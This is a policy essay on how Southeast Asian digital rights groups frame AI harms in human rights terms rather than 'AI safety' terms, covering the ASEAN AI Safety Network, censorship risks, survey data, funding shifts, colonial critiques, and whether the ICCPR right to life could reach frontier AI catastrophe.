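| Assessment of risks to workers and local data | Kuala Lumpur | Develop a shared method |
| An independent oversight body | Kuala Lumpur | Little, since it assists government officials |
| Redress and clear liability | Kuala Lumpur | Little, since these need national law |
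| A right to opt out | Manila | Recommend it |
| Consultation at every stage | Manila | Practise it in its own work |

Cornelius Damar Hanung of FORUM-ASIA said ASEAN had shown strong rhetorical commitment and moderate coordination, but had persistently lacked effective implementation and monitoring of results. The safety network's missed start date fits that description.

### Two meanings of "safety"

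Southeast Asian governments also use the word "safety" for policies on what people may post online. In 2025, ASEAN's information ministers endorsed a declaration on safe and responsible social media use that dealt with disinformation, hate speech and online exploitation, according to CADE's *ASEAN Ministers endorse Kuala Lumpur Declaration for safer digital space*. The ministers also stressed the need to protect free expression. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement covers both online safety and cooperation on AI.

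These policies respond to real harm, such as the deepfake frauds EngageMedia has recorded. But EngageMedia and Manushya have both complained that a government with the power to remove dangerous falsehoods can also use it against critics, by labelling their claims as such.

The two meanings could merge in the ASEAN AI Safety Network, because governments named misinformation among the risks that motivated it. If the network recommended that platforms label or remove misleading AI-generated content, a member state could adopt a vague version of that rule, let officials decide what is misleading, and present the result as regional best practice on AI safety.

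This danger is an inference from how governments use the word. No Southeast Asian rights group appears to have raised it publicly about the network, which can't order anyone to remove a post and has not yet published any guidance. Still, the danger would give a group such as CIJ, which has defended free expression for more than two decades, a practical reason to take part early. Such a group could ask for a definition of AI safety that covers faults in AI systems and harm to identifiable people but excludes criticism of the government.

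Frontier safety advocates also have a reason to want AI safety work kept separate from policing political speech. Tests for loss of control or for help with weapons don't require a ministry to judge such speech. If people in the region first hear "AI safety" used to justify deleting a joke about a president, they are likely to distrust the term when someone uses it to warn about a dangerous model.

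## Why rights language dominates the regional debate

Rights groups in Southeast Asia already have the vocabulary of human rights, so they can criticise AI without using the term "AI safety". Their preference for rights language has several plausible explanations: they have experience of abusive governments, human rights law gives them somewhere to complain, their history and funding lie in human rights and media work, and some of the region's writers see AI as a continuation of colonial rule. More than one of these can be true, but each would lead the groups to say different things at different times.

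### What rights language looks like

One example is Digital Rights Foundation's *Convening Declaration on a Just Digital Future* (2026), which civil society groups from ten countries adopted in Bangkok in April 2026. It would fit on a page and mentions AI once, together with online platforms.

| Who should act | What the signatories want | Harm they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Protection of expression, association, assembly, privacy and cross-border solidarity | Repression and surveillance |
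| Companies | Human rights assessments, and changes to platform design and business incentives | Harmful design, monopoly power, structural inequality |
| Developers and system designers | Ethics, accountability and human rights built into technology | None specified |
| Donors | Long-term, flexible core funding, with priorities set jointly | None specified |

The signatories also object that people without digital access have no say over the systems that affect them. They want children, transgender people and other marginalised groups to help shape the rules. They don't mention loss of control, extinction or frontier models.

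The signatories use rights as a moral and political language. Their declaration has little legal content: it cites no treaty and accuses no particular government or company. Under human rights law, states hold most of the duties and companies are expected to respect rights, but a foundation is not obliged to offer flexible grants.

Only one of the 14 cosignatories, the Myanmar Internet Project, has a recognisably Southeast Asian name. Most of the others come from Pakistan, India, Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, though Stop Online Harm may be from Southeast Asia and the Tech Global Institute works in the region. The declaration came from Bangkok but is mainly a South Asian text. The two regions share its vocabulary, which is a reason to doubt any explanation that applies to Southeast Asia alone.

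### The state as the nearest danger

People tend to judge a new technology by how powerful institutions used the last one. If the police have prosecuted a group's members over Facebook posts, the group will want to know how the police plan to use AI before it worries about what AI might do by itself.

The experience behind this explanation is well documented. *Whose Indo-Pacific?* (Khoo, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 activists, academics and practitioners, most of them from Southeast Asia. They described governments that treat protest, migration and environmental campaigns as security threats. Malaysian interviewees considered freedom of expression, association and assembly their most immediate struggles. A Malaysiakini commentary, *SEA's struggle for truth amid AI and authoritarianism* (2025), lists AI alongside repressive laws and disinformation as a means of silencing dissent. The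 local records of harm in Indonesia and the Philippines also include police and surveillance cases.

Experience of repression is probably a better explanation for why the groups list surveillance and free expression first than for why they frame their concerns as rights. AlgorithmWatch raises many of the same concerns in Germany and Switzerland, where activists run much smaller risks. Repression can also discourage rights language. Governments in the region accuse groups with foreign funding of being "foreign agents", so a frightened organisation might well prefer a technical word such as "safety".

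### Does the public share these priorities?

Opinion polls should show whether ordinary people have drawn the same lesson from their governments. The best regional data come from the 2021 World Risk Poll, for which Gallup surveyed more than 125,000 people in 121 countries. Gallup described AI as machines or robots that can "think and make decisions on their own" and asked respondents whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

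*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of respondents in the region expected AI to mostly help and 27% expected it to mostly harm. Worldwide, 39% expected it to mostly help. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, while about half of respondents in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore were optimistic. Women were less hopeful than men (30% against 36%), with the widest gap in Cambodia.

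Vietnam does not fit the explanation from experience well. It is a one-party state that imprisons bloggers, yet 50% of its respondents were optimistic about AI, the highest share in the region. Some may have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. Among individuals, though, distrust of government is associated with distrust of AI. Roupakia and colleagues report that 39% of people who thought their government cared about them "a lot" expected AI to mostly help, compared with 29% of those who thought it did not care at all.

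Public opinion is closest to the rights groups' views on personal data. Gallup found that 43% of respondents in Southeast Asia were "very worried" that someone could steal their information online, about twice the world average of 21%. Only Latin America and the Caribbean had a higher figure. This fits the groups' long campaign for data protection, but the question was about theft, and many respondents were probably thinking of scammers rather than the police.

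All these answers also predate ChatGPT. Roupakia and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which about 80% of respondents in Indonesia and Thailand agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos asked a different question, so the two results don't show whether opinion in Indonesia changed. They suggest that rights groups are more worried about AI than the public in their countries. The groups therefore can't easily claim to speak for majority opinion, though this isn't a strong objection to them, since their job includes defending unpopular minorities. As Roupakia and colleagues describe them, neither survey asked about extinction, so frontier safety advocates can't cite them as evidence of public support either.

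### Somewhere to complain

Human rights law gives activists a party with legal duties and a procedure for holding it to them. Every UN member state goes through the Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments question its record every few years and non-governmental groups can submit reports. States that have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also answer to the UN Human Rights Committee, and the Philippines lets individuals bring complaints to the committee. Manushya used another UN channel in March 2026, when it sent its views on digital repression to the UN human rights office.

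Frontier safety offers such a group little by comparison. No company in Manila or Jakarta trains a leading model, testing happens inside foreign companies and a few government institutes, and an activist worried about loss of control has no official to write to. On this explanation, groups use rights language because someone is obliged to answer a complaint about rights.

Ratification of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not fully explain why groups use rights language. Malaysia, Singapore, Brunei and Myanmar have not ratified it, yet CIJ in Malaysia and the Myanmar Internet Project use much the same language as groups in the Philippines. ASEAN is even harder to explain this way, because Khoo found that groups often get a hearing there only after rewriting sensitive demands in neutral terms. For example, they present work on the rights of sexual minorities as public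 health and environmental justice as climate adaptation.

The organisations behind "Rights at the Core" criticised ASEAN's digital documents for lacking rights-based language, according to Bulatlat's *Civil society pushes for rights based digital future in ASEAN* (2026). FMA's director, Liza Garcia, complained in June 2026 that the peoples of the region were "left in the dark" about ASEAN's digital trade agreement. Institutional incentives alone would not explain these criticisms, so the groups evidently have some commitment to rights language beyond its usefulness, at least in ASEAN.

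The ASEAN AI Safety Network could soon provide a better test of this explanation. If it gives civil society a seat or a way to report incidents, groups that mainly want a way to be heard should start describing some of their concerns as safety problems.

### Old habits and old funders

The groups also had long histories before they took up AI. In 2008 the Ford Foundation, an American grant-maker, gave EngageMedia $337,045 for a video-sharing site and listed civil and human rights among the grant's topics, according to the foundation's *EngageMedia Collective, Inc*. DAKILA, a Philippine group that now works on digital rights with EngageMedia and FMA, began in 2005 as a collective of artists and activists. People with this background know how to document abuses and run campaigns, but few would know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

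Funders can reinforce these habits, because groups have to describe their work as something funders will support. Khoo found that environmental groups sometimes had to present their projects as climate work even when the community's main concern was land or livelihoods. The same pressure could lead digital rights groups to keep describing their work in terms of rights.

The aid cuts of 2025 come close to a natural experiment. If rights language depended on money from governments that promoted rights, it should have faded when the money went. Phet Sayo, EngageMedia's director, said the loss of funds from the American aid agency USAID "hit us overnight" and forced partners in Cambodia and Bangladesh to scale back almost immediately (Jahangir, *100 Days of Trump*, 2025). In a survey by the Tech Global Institute, 71% of digital rights organisations in Global Majority countries had already reduced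 their programmes. *Surveying the Global Democracy Sector 2025* (IFES, 2025) found that 84% of the democracy and governance groups it surveyed around the world had lost funding because of cuts by the United States or other governments. Most had found some new support, but only 5% said it mostly made up for the loss.

Sayo predicted that groups would change their language to suit funders. He feared they would stop using words such as "human rights" and "feminism" in funding proposals, and said his own organisation had considered deleting social media posts critical of President Trump. Some groups were thinking of asking China for money.

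More than a year later, the groups were still talking about rights in public. EngageMedia, with FMA and DAKILA, held the fourth Digital Rights Asia-Pacific Assembly in Manila from 8 to 10 June 2026. It drew more than 600 people, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Digital rights advocates gather in PH* (2026), up from 531 in Kuala Lumpur the year before. EngageMedia's *The DRAPAC26 programme is now live!* (2026) lists the topics as surveillance and spyware, AI governance, the power of platforms, disinformation, internet shutdowns and gender-based violence.

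The cuts did affect what people discussed. The organisers devoted one of the two main tracks to platforms, databases and skills that groups could share, and cited limited funding as a reason. The number of sessions fell from over 100 to about 60, although proposals rose from over 300 to over 450. Attendance may also be partly due to the cancellation a month earlier of RightsCon, the large international digital rights conference. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Building collective resistance in shrinking civic spaces across Asia-Pacific* (2026) links the cancellation to the fragility of civic space.

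The Manila assembly is evidence against the idea that activists talk about rights because Washington pays them to, but funding may still influence them in subtler ways. Much of the remaining money comes from organisations that also work on rights, such as Oxfam, which supported the assembly. Groups that had closed or changed their focus would not have attended. Sayo was worried about proposals, which outsiders rarely see.

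### How much safety money reaches the region?

Funding could also pull rights groups the other way, towards the frontier agenda, if AI safety funders supported them. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million for AI safety worldwide in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin doesn't show what share reached Southeast Asia.

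The few regional figures are much smaller. In 2025 the foundation Luminate committed $110,000 over twelve months to DotAsia for AI Safety Asia, according to Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation*. Luminate is not among the safety funders in the bulletin, and it recorded the grant under "Information Ecosystems". On Manifund, a public grant application site, the organisers of a safety fellowship in Manila wrote that the region had "barely any other" training of this kind. They offered participants about $178 each for a course that took 10 to 15 hours a week. Applicants have a reason to stress how neglected their field is, but these figures are consistent with their claim.

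The region's rights groups have had little financial reason to start talking about safety, and nobody knows whether they would if the money arrived. If they did, they would already know some of the people involved, since DotAsia's chief executive, Edmon Chung, sits on the board of EngageMedia.

### AI as a colonial inheritance

The Malaysian analyst Elina Noor offers one reason, arguing that AI in Southeast Asia belongs to a history of outsiders collecting data about the region to control it. Her argument in *Southeast Asia’s digital future should be more than replicas of the past* begins with colonial officials who counted and mapped people for policymakers in distant capitals. Their records supported stereotypes that helped colonial powers conquer people and then divide them. Many of the categories outlived colonial rule. Malaysia, for example, still usually records a child of a mixed marriage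 under one ethnicity.

Noor sees a digital parallel in location tagging, biometric surveillance and software that recognises behaviour. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Ethics, Digital Technologies, & AI* (2022), she said that companies in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen draw much of their power from data and markets in Asia, Africa and Latin America. She is also sceptical of the usual remedy for biased systems, collecting more data from the people they leave out. Some Indigenous communities elsewhere have refused to contribute their languages, and she thinks governments should take such refusals seriously. She wants historians and anthropologists to advise ASEAN on AI, and recommends learning from Māori language tools, which Māori people built under their own data rules.

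Some activists clearly think along these lines. EngageMedia's *DRAPAC25 Public Report* says that participants in the 2025 assembly often brought up "data colonialism" and "surveillance capitalism". Only 117 people filled in the cards behind this finding, and EngageMedia warns against generalising from them. A year later, Manushya Foundation went to Manila to oppose "techno-colonialism", as it wrote in *Manushya at #DRAPAC2026* (2026).

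The colonial argument has two problems as an explanation for rights language. First, EngageMedia was already writing about AI and human rights in 2019, so talk of colonialism may have given the groups a deeper justification for a position they already held. Second, a theory of empire doesn't lead naturally to human rights law, which concerns what a particular state owes a particular person. The theory is just as compatible with the frontier agenda, because if a few foreign companies built a system that nobody could stop, people in Southeast Asia would once again live with the results of decisions made far away.

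### Whose rights?

The sharpest regional complaint about the rights framing comes from Tan Wah Piow, although he wants more of it. Tan is a former Singaporean student leader who has lived in exile in London since 1976. In *Why AI debates ignore the world’s 800 million poorest people*, he criticised a conference on AI and human rights at which he spoke in Bangkok in August 2025. The article appeared on the website of Aliran, a Malaysian reform group that does not necessarily share his views.

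More than three dozen experts from Southeast Asia and Europe discussed subjects such as privacy, surveillance and parliaments' use of AI, but Tan Wah Piow heard nothing about the economic rights of the poor. He wrote that speakers considered how Thailand's 700 parliamentarians might use AI, but not how Timor-Leste could take part with poor broadband and no money for software licences. They also didn't consider what use AI was to people in northeastern Thailand who own phones but can't afford data. He blames a Western habit, left over from the Cold War, of treating freedom from the state as more important than food, health care or housing.

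Parts of the article are careless. He gives no evidence for his claim that traditional rights advocates serve fewer than 1% of humanity. He also suggests that China's success in reducing poverty has lessons for AI, but most of that progress came before the technologies he mentions. His complaint about the conference may still be fair. It is less fair to the region's rights groups as a whole, since FMA's workshops put work first and the signatories in Bangkok called access to technology a fundamental right. His complaint is also about which rights people choose to discuss, and the rights framing doesn't prevent activists from using the treaty on economic and social rights that has existed since 1966.

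### Harm that has not happened

Catastrophe is a harder problem for rights law. Courts and UN committees usually require a victim, an act that caused the harm, and somebody responsible for the act. Loss of control has no victims yet, the developer by definition would not have intended it, and several companies might have contributed to the system. The developer would probably be in the United States or China, where a Thai or Philippine regulator has little power. Compensation, which matters a lot to rights groups in other cases, would be useless after extinction.

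The best legal reply relies on the right to life, which Article 6 of the covenant protects. In General Comment 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee explained that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The committee also expects states to control companies on their territory whose activities foreseeably endanger people abroad. This resolves much of the difficulty about perpetrators, because the test is whether a government took reasonable precautions, whoever or whatever caused the danger.

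It is less clear how distant a threat can be and still count. In 2019 the committee decided the case of Ioane Teitiota, whom New Zealand had sent back to Kiribati despite rising seas. It accepted that climate change could in principle threaten life seriously enough to prevent a deportation, but it ruled against him, partly because Kiribati still had ten to fifteen years to protect its people. A complaint about loss of control over AI would have weaker evidence behind it, because scientists can measure sea levels, while estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rely on expert judgment and laboratory tests.

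The states with the most power over developers are the hardest to hold to account under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has ratified the covenant but doesn't allow individual complaints, and it disputes that its duties under it apply abroad. China has not ratified it.

A group could start with its own government instead. Indonesia and the Philippines have both ratified the covenant and joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, so it would be difficult for either to argue now that the danger was unforeseeable. Neither can stop a company from training a model in California, but local activists could ask what precautions their government has taken since 2023, such as requiring foreign providers to report serious incidents or supporting international limits. No rights group in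 the region appears to have tried this argument yet. It would let groups address both police surveillance and loss of control in one submission to the UN, without having to agree on which is the real AI problem.
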